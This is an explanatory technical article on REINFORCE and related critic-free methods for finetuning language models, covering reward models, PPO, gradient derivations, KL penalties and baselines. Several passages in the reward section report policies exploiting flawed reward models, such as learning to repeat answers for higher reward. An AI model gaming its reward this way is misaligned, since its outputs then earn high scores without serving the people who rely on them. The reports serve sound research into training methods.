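# REINFORCE: finetuning language models by reinforcement learning without a critic

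## The setting: training a language model from a reward

REINFORCE is a reinforcement-learning algorithm. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a number (the reward) for each attempt, and changes so as to earn higher rewards later. In each round of training a language model this way, the model writes answers to some prompts, and a program or another model gives each answer a reward. The algorithm then updates the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-reward answers more likely. The best-known methods also train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward before an answer is complete. REINFORCE has no critic, so it is simpler and needs less computation, but in theory its updates are noisier. Researchers disagree about how much the noise matters in practice.

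### Tokens, completions and the expected reward

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, stopping when it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. A completion is everything the model writes in answer to one prompt, including any commands or tool calls. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that chooses actions with certain probabilities, so a language model in training is a policy.

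The random drawing is essential. Ten runs on the same prompt give ten different completions, some better than others, and the algorithm learns from these differences.

The model usually receives a single reward, after it finishes a completion. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, covered this case with an "episodic" version of the algorithm, which runs for a number of time steps and receives one reward at the end. For a language model, each token is a step, and there can be many of them. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek let its model write up to 32,768 tokens per completion, and later up to 65,536, with one total reward for each completion. That reward alone does not show which tokens deserve credit. One way to avoid dividing credit among tokens is to treat the entire completion as one action. Ahmadian,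 Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that this makes more sense than treating every token as a separate action when only full completions earn a reward.

The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected reward, the average over all prompts and over everything the policy might write in answer to them:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x, y) \,\right]$$

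Here θ is the weights, x is a prompt from the training set D, y is a completion that the policy π draws for that prompt, and r(x, y) is its reward. If the policy solves an arithmetic problem in three attempts out of ten, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward on that prompt is 0.3. An update that raises it to 0.4 counts as progress even if the policy could already have written every solution it now writes. A reward of 1 or 0 doesn't show how to change the weights, so REINFORCE's gradient formula also uses the probabilities of the completions.

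### Copying answers and trying them out

Supervised finetuning, the main alternative, requires answers that people have already written. Each update raises the probability of every token in the written answer, so the model learns to copy it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used both methods to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. For the supervised stage, contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The reinforcement-learning stage used 31,000 prompts without human answers; the model generated the answers, and each needed only a reward.

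Reinforcement learning can therefore work where no good examples exist, and it can strengthen solutions that no human annotator would have thought of. DeepSeek made this argument for skipping supervised finetuning in R1-Zero, a model it trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a critic-free relative of REINFORCE that compares several completions of the same prompt. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, average accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added supervised stages back for the final R1 model. Most systems use supervised finetuning first, to get a model whose answers are good enough for some of them to earn a reward, and then apply reinforcement learning.

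Training is online when the policy keeps producing new completions as it changes, and offline when all the completions come from a fixed earlier model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, compared the two by finetuning a model with 1.3 billion weights on its own correct solutions, drawn either from the starting model (offline) or from the current one (online). The two runs performed about equally well early on, which makes sense because the current model was still nearly the same as the starting one. Later the online run did clearly better on both benchmarks.

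On-policy is a stricter term than online. It means that the completions in an update come from the exact weights that the update will change. Large systems are often online without being quite on-policy. DeepSeek, for example, generated 8,192 completions at a time and split them into 16 batches, with one update per batch. By the last batch, the weights had already changed fifteen times since the completions were generated. The derivation of REINFORCE assumes on-policy data, and small violations of that assumption can grow into large problems.

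### Two sources of reward

Many requests have no single correct answer to check a reply against. If a user asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm about a career, people can only judge which of two replies is better. A reward model turns such comparisons into numbers. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine completions for each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. They then removed the last layer of a finetuned language model and trained the model to output a single number for a prompt and completion. The difference between the numbers for two completions represents the log odds that a contractor would prefer one to the other, so a difference of 1 corresponds to preferring the higher-rated completion about 73% of the time. Once trained, the reward model can rate any number of new completions without further human work. Researchers call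 the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A reward model only approximates the judgments of the people whose rankings it learns from, and those people do not fully agree with one another. The contractors for InstructGPT agreed about 73 percent of the time. Reward models tested on contractors whose rankings were not used in training predicted the preferred completion about 70 percent of the time. Optimization tends to exploit the reward model's errors. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) trained models on questions from the website StackExchange using PPO, the critic-based method described below, and found that the policy often learned to repeat its answers because the flawed reward model gave repetition higher rewards. The usual protection is a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy drifts away from the reference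 model, a frozen copy of its starting point.

For tasks with a definite right answer, a short program can replace the reward model. Such a reward is called "verifiable", or checkable. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open training recipe, gave the approach its common name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One of its datasets was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The program extracts the last number in the completion and compares it with the stored answer. The reward is 10 if they match and 0 otherwise. Training with PPO on this reward and two similar ones, for harder mathematics and for following formatting instructions, raised the smaller Tulu model's accuracy on GSM8K from 84.3 to 87.6 percent.

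DeepSeek used the same idea on a larger scale. For mathematics, it compared the model's final answer, which had to be in a fixed format, with the reference answer. For programming, it ran the model's code against hidden tests. It left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily determine whether they were correct. It did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs. It saw no alternative to them for general requests, such as creative writing, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports adding preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Checkable rewards can also be wrong, however, because a program that compares final numbers gives a lucky guess the same reward as sound reasoning.

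### What a critic does and what it costs

A critic takes an unfinished completion and predicts the reward it will get. Suppose the policy is halfway through a mathematics problem and the critic predicts a reward of 0.3. The policy then writes a line that simplifies the equation, and the prediction rises to 0.6. Training can now give credit to that line before the final answer is known. Training can also compare the actual reward with the prediction, so that a reward of 1 counts for more on a problem where the critic predicted a low reward. Both uses reduce the noise in the updates if the predictions are good.

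Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI published in 2017, is the standard method with a critic. It draws a batch of completions, collects their rewards, and uses the critic to compute an advantage for every token, which is roughly how much better the outcome after that token was than the critic predicted. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO may use the same batch for several updates (four in the checkable-reward runs of *Tulu 3*), which reduces the amount of text to generate but lets the policy move away from the weights that produced the batch. PPO limits this drift by clipping, which means that a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction, commonly 20 percent, in the favoured direction. The critic is trained on the same completions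 so that its predictions keep up with the changing policy.

With a reward model, PPO can hold four models in memory at once, as Ahmadian and colleagues point out, and two of them are in training. A frozen model needs memory for little more than its weights, but a model in training also needs it for gradients and for the running statistics that the optimizer keeps about every weight.

| | Reward model | Checkable reward |
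|---|---|---|
| In training under PPO | policy, critic | policy, critic |
| In training under REINFORCE | policy | policy |
| Frozen, under either method | reference model, reward model | reference model |

The reference model is needed only for the KL penalty, so a run without the penalty can drop it too. Santacroce and colleagues put the memory needs of PPO at more than three times those of supervised finetuning. They estimated that PPO on a Llama model with 7 billion weights would need 220 gigabytes with a single completion per batch, more than two of their 80-gigabyte processors could hold. They scaled this figure up from smaller configurations because running that one was too expensive.

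Dropping the critic can save both memory and computation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that moving from PPO to GRPO frees close to half the run's memory. That is plausible when the critic is as large as the policy, which *DeepSeekMath* describes as typical, but some critics are much smaller. The largest InstructGPT model had 175 billion weights, while its critic started as a copy of a reward model with 6 billion, so removing the critic would have freed only a small fraction of the memory. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to carry out tasks on a computer's command line. At the largest batch size, GRPO matched PPO's accuracy with 18 to 29 percent less computation. Most of the remaining computation went to generating completions, which a run needs with or without a critic.

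A critic can also be inaccurate. *DeepSeekMath* notes that a reward on the last token alone makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every earlier token. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) names inaccurate predictions on long completions as a source of instability. In the Tulu experiments, accuracy was highest when the critic began as a copy of a reward model. REINFORCE avoids these problems by giving every token in a completion the same weight in the update, but it therefore can't distinguish the line that solved the problem from the lines around it.

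### From 1992 to the present

Williams coined the name REINFORCE in 1992 as an acronym for the form of the update, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". He was writing about small networks of randomly firing units, and he knew of critics, which others already used for tasks with delayed rewards. Thirty years later, critics had become standard. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, recalls that many early efforts after ChatGPT built on PPO because OpenAI was known to use a variant of it. In February 2024, two papers independently dropped the critic. *DeepSeekMath* replaced it with group comparisons but kept PPO's clipping. Ahmadian and colleagues returned to REINFORCE, arguing that a pretrained language model starts out so capable that it has little need for PPO's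 safeguards against noise. Wei and colleagues report that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the success of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, but that interest in critics has since revived.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical analysis is the most general evidence about REINFORCE, because it holds for any model and reward that meet its assumptions. Williams proved that the average update points in a direction that raises the expected reward. His proof does not show how far a single update can differ from that average, and he conceded that his results gave no basis for choosing between baselines, the numbers that the algorithm subtracts from the reward to reduce noise.

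Controlled comparisons fill some of that gap. Researchers train the same model on the same prompts with two algorithms, so that a difference in accuracy has few possible causes. But these comparisons cover a narrow range of conditions. Of the more than 1,200 training runs by Wei and colleagues, only 96 involved language models, and all the runs on command-line tasks started from one model with one random seed. Many comparisons also test GRPO instead of REINFORCE, and GRPO's clipping and rescaling can change the result.

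In some runs, the reward climbs for a while and then collapses. To diagnose the collapse, researchers repeat the run with one suspected cause removed. This can establish what broke a particular system but gives little evidence of how often others will break in the same way. Reports from working systems show that a method works at full scale, in a model that people use. But a recipe like DeepSeek-R1's combines several stages of supervised and reinforcement learning, so you can't tell from the finished model what the choice of algorithm contributed.

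Accuracy and reward also don't show what the policy has learned to do to earn them. Researchers can measure this by counting specific behaviours in completions from different points in training. DeepSeek counted the word "wait", which R1-Zero at some point began to use much more often while reconsidering its reasoning. Such a count can reveal a habit that the reward has strengthened without anyone asking for it, but a further experiment is needed to find out whether the habit helps the model solve problems.

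## How REINFORCE turns rewards into weight updates

The gradient of the expected reward gives the direction to move each weight to raise that reward. It has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the expected reward changes as that weight increases. REINFORCE estimates the gradient from a batch of completions and their rewards, then moves each weight a small step in proportion to its entry.

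### The gradient as an average

Take a single prompt x. The expected reward is the sum of the rewards of all possible completions, each multiplied by its probability:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

A change in the weights changes the probabilities, but a given completion still earns the same reward. The gradient, written ∇, therefore acts only on the probabilities:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y r(x, y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

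No computer can evaluate this sum, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ completions of just ten tokens. The usual way to estimate such a large sum is to sample terms according to their probabilities, which requires each term to be multiplied by a probability. Here the factor is ∇π, and as Lambert points out in *Lecture 3*, ∇π is not a probability distribution, so you can't sample from it.

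A rule from calculus solves the problem. The derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, so the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p. Substituting this puts the probability back in front:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

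The quantity ∇log π is the score of the completion, which Williams called its "characteristic eligibility". It is the direction in which to move the weights to make that completion more likely. The gradient of the expected reward is thus the average of reward times score, and a batch of N prompts with one completion each gives an estimate of it:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x_i, y_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

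The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages to the true gradient over many batches. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) gives two conditions for this. The prompts must be drawn at random from the training distribution, and every completion must eventually end, which a length limit guarantees.

The logarithm keeps the update from counting a completion's probability twice. Suppose one completion has a probability of 0.1 and another 0.001. The policy generates the first a hundred times as often, so the first already contributes a hundred times as many terms to the estimate. If the update used the gradient of the probability itself, the probability would also affect the size of each term. The score avoids this because it measures change relative to the current probability.

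### Three possible completions

A small example makes it possible to check the formula by hand. Suppose that a policy can write only three completions, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that only A is correct. The policy stores one adjustable number, a logit, for each completion, and converts the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

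A real language model uses the same function to turn the outputs of its last layer into token probabilities. Differentiating log p gives a score of one minus the completion's probability for the completion's own logit, and minus the corresponding probability for each other logit. Williams derived the version for two outcomes, in which the score is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the probability of a 1, all multiplied by the input.

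| Completion drawn | Probability | Reward | Score | Estimate (reward × score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) | (0, 0, 0) |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0) |

With these rewards, the expected reward is the probability of A, so the exact gradient is easy to compute without sampling. Its entries are 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), −0.5 × 0.3 and −0.5 × 0.2, or (0.25, −0.15, −0.10). REINFORCE uses one row of the table per draw. Half of the draws are A and give (0.5, −0.3, −0.2), and the other half give zero, so the average is also (0.25, −0.15, −0.10).

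Adding the exact gradient to the logits raises the probability of A from 0.5 to about 0.59. An update from a single draw either raises it too far, to about 0.68, or leaves it unchanged. The single-draw estimates average to the exact gradient, but none of them equals it, which is why their variance matters so much.

B and C become less likely even though their own rewards contribute nothing, because the three probabilities must add up to 1. The scores, weighted by probability, also average to zero: 0.5 times the first row's score, plus 0.3 times the second's, plus 0.2 times the third's, is (0, 0, 0). This holds for any policy because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and the average score equals that sum of gradients. Much of the theory of REINFORCE depends on the average score being zero.

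### Why the reward needs no derivative

Neural networks normally learn by differentiating the quantity being improved with respect to the weights, which requires every step between the two to be differentiable. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comedy of Estimators* that two steps between a language model's weights and its reward are not. Sampling turns probabilities into a discrete choice of token, and a reward program such as a test suite returns only pass or fail.

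REINFORCE avoids both breaks. The reward only multiplies the score in its formula, so it can be any number, whether from a neural network, a compiler or a person. The only derivative needed is that of the log-probability, which varies smoothly with the weights. The expected reward also varies smoothly, even if every reward is 0 or 1, because a small change in the weights slightly changes how often the policy passes the tests.

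The same reasoning covers tasks in which the policy calls outside tools. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimization, writes the probability of an entire episode as a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the weights. A policy can therefore learn to use a search engine without anyone modelling how the search engine works. The training code includes only the text that the policy wrote in the sum, not the text that the tool returned.

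Because REINFORCE uses only the reward's value and not its derivative, it has a measure of how good each completion was but no direct information about how to improve it. If all the completions in a batch are wrong and earn 0, the plain REINFORCE update is zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

### From completions to tokens

The probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The log-probability is therefore a sum, and so is the score:

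$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here T is the number of tokens and y₍<t₎ is the sequence of tokens before the t-th. Summing logarithms also avoids numerical underflow. A completion of 1,000 tokens with a typical probability of 0.8 each has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁷, which is too small for the number formats used in training, but its logarithm is about −223, which they can represent.

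The reward multiplies the whole sum, so it scales every token's score equally. This is why REINFORCE can't single out the decisive step. Williams's episodic algorithm already had this form, multiplying the sum of the eligibilities from all time steps by the reward minus a baseline.

Tokens with the same multiplier can still get different updates. By the softmax formula, each unit of reward pushes the chosen token's logit by only 0.01 if the token had probability 0.99, but by 0.9 if it had probability 0.1. The update therefore mainly affects tokens where the policy could easily have written something else, and barely affects those that were nearly certain, such as the second half of a long word.

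### One action or many

Researchers describe the same training in two ways, which Wolfe calls the bandit formulation and the Markov decision process in *REINFORCE*, an introduction for practitioners. The bandit formulation treats the whole completion as a single action. In the Markov decision process, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far.

When each token is treated as a separate action, it makes sense to multiply its score only by the rewards that arrive from that token onward, since a token can't affect what came before it. If the only reward arrives at the end, the future reward is the same for every token. Plain REINFORCE then computes the same update from a given completion whether it treats the completion as one action or as many. The two updates match on every completion, not just on average.

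It does make a difference when rewards arrive along the way. Suppose that a completion has two parts, with scores s₁ and s₂, and that the policy earns r₁ after the first part and r₂ after the second. The whole-completion update and the per-token update are:

$$(r_1 + r_2)(s_1 + s_2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (r_1 + r_2)\,s_1 + r_2\,s_2$$

The two gradients differ by r₁s₂. r₁ is already fixed when the policy writes the second part, and the score s₂ averages to zero over everything the policy might write next. The difference therefore averages to zero, and the two gradients are equal in expectation. OpenAI recommends the per-token form in such cases because the extra term only adds noise.

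The agreement fails if the per-token version discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor below 1 for each step of delay, but language model training typically uses no discount. It can also fail if a critic's prediction replaces part of the actual reward, because errors in the prediction then bias the gradient. And it fails if the completions come from different weights than the ones being updated. Han and Hu show that correcting for this with importance ratios makes the whole-completion and per-token versions estimate gradients of different objectives. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) treats the per-token objective as a first-order approximation to the whole-completion one, which is accurate as long as the two sets of weights produce similar probabilities.

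Ahmadian and colleagues tested the two formulations on human-preference rewards. Their whole-completion method was REINFORCE with a moving average of past rewards as its baseline. Their per-token method, "vanilla policy gradient", trained another network to predict a baseline for each token. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the ones in the datasets. On summarization, it preferred the REINFORCE model's answer over the dataset's 70.7 percent of the time, and the per-token model's 70.4 percent of the time. On dialogue, the figures were 37.9 and 36.4 percent for models based on Pythia, and 55.3 and 52.3 percent for models based on Llama.

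Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that there is no need to model partial completions. Their results support this as practical advice, since the simpler method did at least as well. The results are weaker evidence about whether a token or a completion is the right unit of action, because the two methods also had different baselines. Both gradients point the same way on average, so the gaps must come from noise, from the baselines or from chance. A narrower conclusion is that the extra network was not worth adding in these experiments. The per-token description remains useful for methods that treat tokens differently, such as PPO with its critic.

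### The KL penalty: in the reward or in the loss

Deducting the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference model, turns the reward into:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the policy is four times as likely as the reference model to write a completion, the deduction is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. A completion that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model gets a bonus instead. Averaged over the policy's own completions, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is never negative. The log ratio is also a sum over tokens. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), token-level programs usually subtract each token's share of the penalty at that token and add the reward model's score at the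 end of the completion.

This shaped reward seems to break the derivation, which assumed that the reward of a given completion does not depend on the weights. R does depend on them, through π. The product rule therefore adds a second term to the gradient, the average of ∇R:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[ R\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta \right] + \mathbb{E}\left[ -\beta\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta \right]$$

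The second term is −β times the average score, which is zero, so REINFORCE can compute R, treat it as a fixed number and proceed as before. *Advantage Matching* (2026) works through this decomposition for the per-token case.

GRPO, as DeepSeek introduced it, leaves the reward unchanged and adds an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss, the quantity that the training software differentiates. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that this is not equivalent to including the penalty in the reward. The weights affect the KL divergence by changing both the log ratio of a given completion and which completions the policy generates. Differentiating the loss on a finished batch accounts only for the change in the log ratio. When the estimate is the plain log ratio, the gradient of that term averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise to the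 updates without keeping the policy close to the reference model.

GRPO uses a less noisy estimate, which adds π_ref/π − 1 to the log ratio. Its average is still the KL divergence, but its derivative is, on average, the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped. This gradient also pulls the policy toward the reference model, but combined with a reward it leads to a different final policy. When the estimate is applied token by token, its derivative also leaves out how one token changes the penalties on later ones. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), a third estimate, half the square of the log ratio, has the wrong average value but the right derivative.

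Shah and colleagues tested how much this matters by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, trying each estimate in each place. They used REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, which is the mean reward of the other completions for the same prompt.

| Estimate of the KL divergence | Placed in the reward | Placed in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log ratio | Correct gradient; stable | No pull on average; unstable at some strengths |
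| Log ratio plus π_ref/π − 1 | Biased gradient; partial or complete collapse | Biased gradient; stable |

Putting the plain log ratio in the reward also gave better models than GRPO's arrangement, which was the other stable one. With β at 0.05, the average relative improvement for Qwen was 6 percent on mathematics tests and 19 percent on college science questions, which were not part of the training. For Llama, it was 16 percent on mathematics and 4 percent on science.

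Tang and Munos found less of a difference. When they trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on mathematics with a weak penalty, the correct gradient and GRPO's version achieved about the same reward for the same distance from the reference model. They suspect that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two divergences were nearly equal. The gap became large only when they trained the small model to imitate one with 70 billion weights, a task in which the two models start far apart. Shah and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out tests, so these results don't contradict theirs, but they suggest that the benefit varies a lot with the task. Putting the log ratio in the reward is still the better default, since it gives the correct gradient and needs no additional computation. The company Thinking Machines offers this option in its training service, and its *Loss Functions* page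 describes the KL term in GRPO's loss as mathematically inconsistent.

### The training loop

The whole algorithm, without a baseline, fits in a few lines:

```
reference = frozen copy of policy

repeat:
    x = random batch of prompts
    y = policy.sample(x)                # one completion per prompt
    r = reward(x, y)                    # one number per completion

    logp     = sum of log policy(token)    over the tokens of y
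    logp_ref = sum of log reference(token) over the tokens of y

    R    = constant(r - beta * (logp - logp_ref))
    loss = -average(R * logp)

    g = gradient of loss with respect to policy.weights
    policy.weights = policy.weights - learning_rate * g
```

Sampling is the slow part because the policy must generate tokens one at a time. Once a completion exists, a single pass through the network gives the log-probabilities of all its tokens. The function `constant` makes the software treat R as a fixed number. Without it, the software would also differentiate the KL deduction inside R and add an unwanted term to the gradient.

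The update is written as a loss because programs for training neural networks take a loss, compute its gradient automatically and move the weights to reduce it. The gradient of −R log π is −R times the score, so reducing this loss moves the weights along the REINFORCE gradient. Thinking Machines sums the loss over the tokens of each completion, as the derivation requires. Some other programs divide this sum by a length. *RLAX* (2025), which describes a large-scale training system, divides by the maximum length, which only rescales the gradient. Dividing by each completion's own length changes how much long completions count relative to short ones.

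The loss is close to that of supervised finetuning. If R were 1 for every completion and the completions came from human annotators, the two losses would be the same. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for incorrect ones, and no KL penalty, each REINFORCE update is a supervised update on the policy's own correct answers, apart from its scale. Unlike in supervised finetuning, the updated policy then generates new answers for the next update.

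A falling REINFORCE loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model is improving, whereas in supervised finetuning it means that the model is getting better at predicting the training answers. In the example with three completions, the average REINFORCE loss is −p log p, where p is the probability of the correct completion A. The loss is 0.35 at the starting point, where p is 0.5. It is lower both for a much worse policy (0.23 at p = 0.1) and for a much better one (0.09 at p = 0.9). As training takes p from 0.1 to 0.9, the loss rises and then falls, while the expected reward improves throughout.

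The loss is just as misleading within a single batch. Its gradient matches that of the expected reward only at the weights that produced the completions, so the guarantee applies only to the first small step. If a completion has a negative reward, repeated steps on the same batch can reduce the loss without limit by pushing that completion's probability toward zero, regardless of which completions become more likely. OpenAI warns that driving the loss down this way usually makes the policy's performance collapse, and advises watching only the average reward.

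## Mathematical analysis of noise: baselines in place of a critic

REINFORCE's updates are noisy because they rely on a limited number of completions. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward r reduces this noise. The advantage, r − b, replaces the reward as the completion's weight in the update. The baseline can come from a critic or from a quantity that is much easier to compute, such as the average reward of other completions.

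### Why a baseline leaves the average update unchanged

Subtracting b from the reward subtracts b times the score from the estimate. If b does not depend on the completion, it is a constant as far as the average over completions is concerned, and it multiplies an average score of zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

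The expected gradient is therefore the same for every b, whether b is 0.5 or a million.

The proof requires b to be independent of the completion it applies to, once the prompt is fixed. Han and Hu point out that this still leaves a lot of freedom. The baseline can be random, and it can depend on the prompt or on other completions of that prompt, because they are sampled independently. A baseline for a single token can also depend on the tokens before it. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) explain in *Le Critique* that it can't depend on anything the token might have influenced. That rules out later tokens, the completion's own reward and any feedback from a tool called in the completion. The baseline can use a reference answer, even if the policy isn't given it.

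The baseline must not depend on the completion being scored. If it were the completion's own reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would never change. The proof that a baseline adds no bias also assumes that the completions come from the current weights. For older completions whose importance ratios the software caps, the average score is generally not zero.

Han and Hu describe the gradient as the covariance between the reward and the score, which means that only differences in reward between completions affect it. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the gradient, but it makes the estimates far noisier.

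### How much noise a baseline removes

In the earlier example with three completions, of which only A earns a reward, the mean reward of 0.5 is a natural baseline.

| Completion drawn | Probability | Estimate without a baseline | Estimate with a baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) | (0.25, −0.15, −0.10) |
| B | 0.3 | (0, 0, 0) | (0.25, −0.35, 0.10) |
| C | 0.2 | (0, 0, 0) | (0.25, 0.15, −0.40) |

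Both columns average to the true gradient, (0.25, −0.15, −0.10). Half of the draws give a zero gradient without a baseline. Subtracting the baseline gives B and C an advantage of −0.5, so drawing either of them makes it less likely, and every draw gives A's logit its true gradient of 0.25.

The total variance is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true gradient. For this policy it is:

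$$\text{Var}(b) = 0.095 - 0.38\,b + 0.62\,b^2$$

The variance falls from 0.095 without a baseline to 0.060 with a baseline of 0.5. Averaging over N completions divides the variance by N, so this baseline reduces the variance as much as generating 58 percent more completions would.

A badly chosen baseline adds noise. At b = 1, the variance is 0.335, more than three times as high as with no baseline. Omitting the baseline can be much worse if the rewards have an arbitrary offset. If A earned 11 and the others 10, the variance without a baseline would be about 66, roughly 700 times higher than without the offset, but the gradient would be the same. Reward models can have such an offset because training on pairwise comparisons fixes only the differences between their outputs.

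### The baseline with the least variance

The best value of b follows from writing out the variance for a general policy. With s for the score and ‖s‖² for its squared length (the sum of its squared entries), the variance is:

$$\text{Var}(b) = \mathbb{E}\left[(r - b)^2 \|s\|^2\right] - \|\nabla J\|^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on b. Setting the derivative of the first term to zero gives:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\, r\, \|s\|^2 \,\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\, \|s\|^2 \,\right]}$$

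Han and Hu derive this formula and credit it to Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004). It is an average reward that gives more weight to completions with longer score vectors. In the example, the squared lengths are 0.38 for A, 0.78 for B and 0.98 for C. The best baseline is 0.19 / 0.62, or 0.306, and it reduces the variance to about 0.037. This baseline is below the mean reward because the wrong completions have the longest score vectors, so keeping their advantages close to zero reduces the variance.

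The mean reward is the best baseline only when the reward and the squared norm of the score are uncorrelated. Han and Hu argue that in language models they are correlated, because longer completions have scores with larger norms and completion length tends to correlate with reward. The mean may then be far from the best baseline.

Even so, practitioners rarely compute b*. The formula needs the squared length of each completion's score, a vector with one entry for every weight in the model. Training software sums the gradients across a batch as it computes them, so it never holds a single completion's score. Computing each score separately would take a lot of extra time or memory, while averaging rewards takes almost no computation.

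### Five baselines that need no critic

The oldest option is a running average of past rewards, which Williams already discussed in 1992. After each batch, the algorithm moves the baseline a small fraction α of the way toward that batch's mean reward. This adds almost no computation, and it keeps the gradient estimate unbiased because the baseline uses only earlier completions. But the baseline is the same for every prompt. If the policy solves half of the prompts 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time, the running average settles near 0.5, and the mean squared advantage is 0.25. With a separate baseline for each prompt, it would be 0.09.

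Another possible baseline is the reward of the greedy completion, which is produced by choosing the most probable token at every step. Researchers at IBM introduced this baseline in 2017 for image captioning, under the name self-critical training, and ReMax (2023) applied it to language models. It is specific to the prompt and unbiased, but it requires generating an extra completion for each prompt, which is not used to train the policy. With right-or-wrong rewards it is also crude, because it can only be 0 or 1. In the example, the greedy completion is A, so the baseline is 1, the value that more than tripled the variance. It works much better when the policy nearly always succeeds, or when a reward model gives finely graded rewards.

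In 2019, Kool, van Hoof and Welling proposed the leave-one-out baseline, which is the basis of RLOO. The policy generates G completions for each prompt, and the baseline for each completion is the mean reward of the others. Each completion therefore both trains the policy and contributes to the baselines of the others. However, with a fixed number of completions per update, a larger G means fewer prompts.

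The group mean, which GRPO uses, averages the rewards of all the completions for a prompt, including the completion's own reward. The batch mean, which the 2025 method REINFORCE++ uses, averages over all the prompts in the batch. It works with one completion per prompt, so a budget of 128 completions can cover 128 prompts instead of 16 with eight completions each. Like the running average, the batch mean doesn't account for differences in difficulty between prompts, though *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) reports similar accuracy for the batch mean and the group mean in a matched test.

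| Baseline | Value for completion i | Extra cost | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | (1 − α) × old value + α × last batch's mean reward | None | None |
| Greedy completion | Reward of the most probable continuation | One unused completion per prompt | None |
| Leave-one-out | Mean reward of the other G − 1 completions | G completions per prompt | None |
| Group mean | Mean reward of all G completions | G completions per prompt | Shrinks the gradient by (G − 1)/G |
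| Batch mean | Mean reward of all N completions in the batch | None | Shrinks the gradient by (N − 1)/N |

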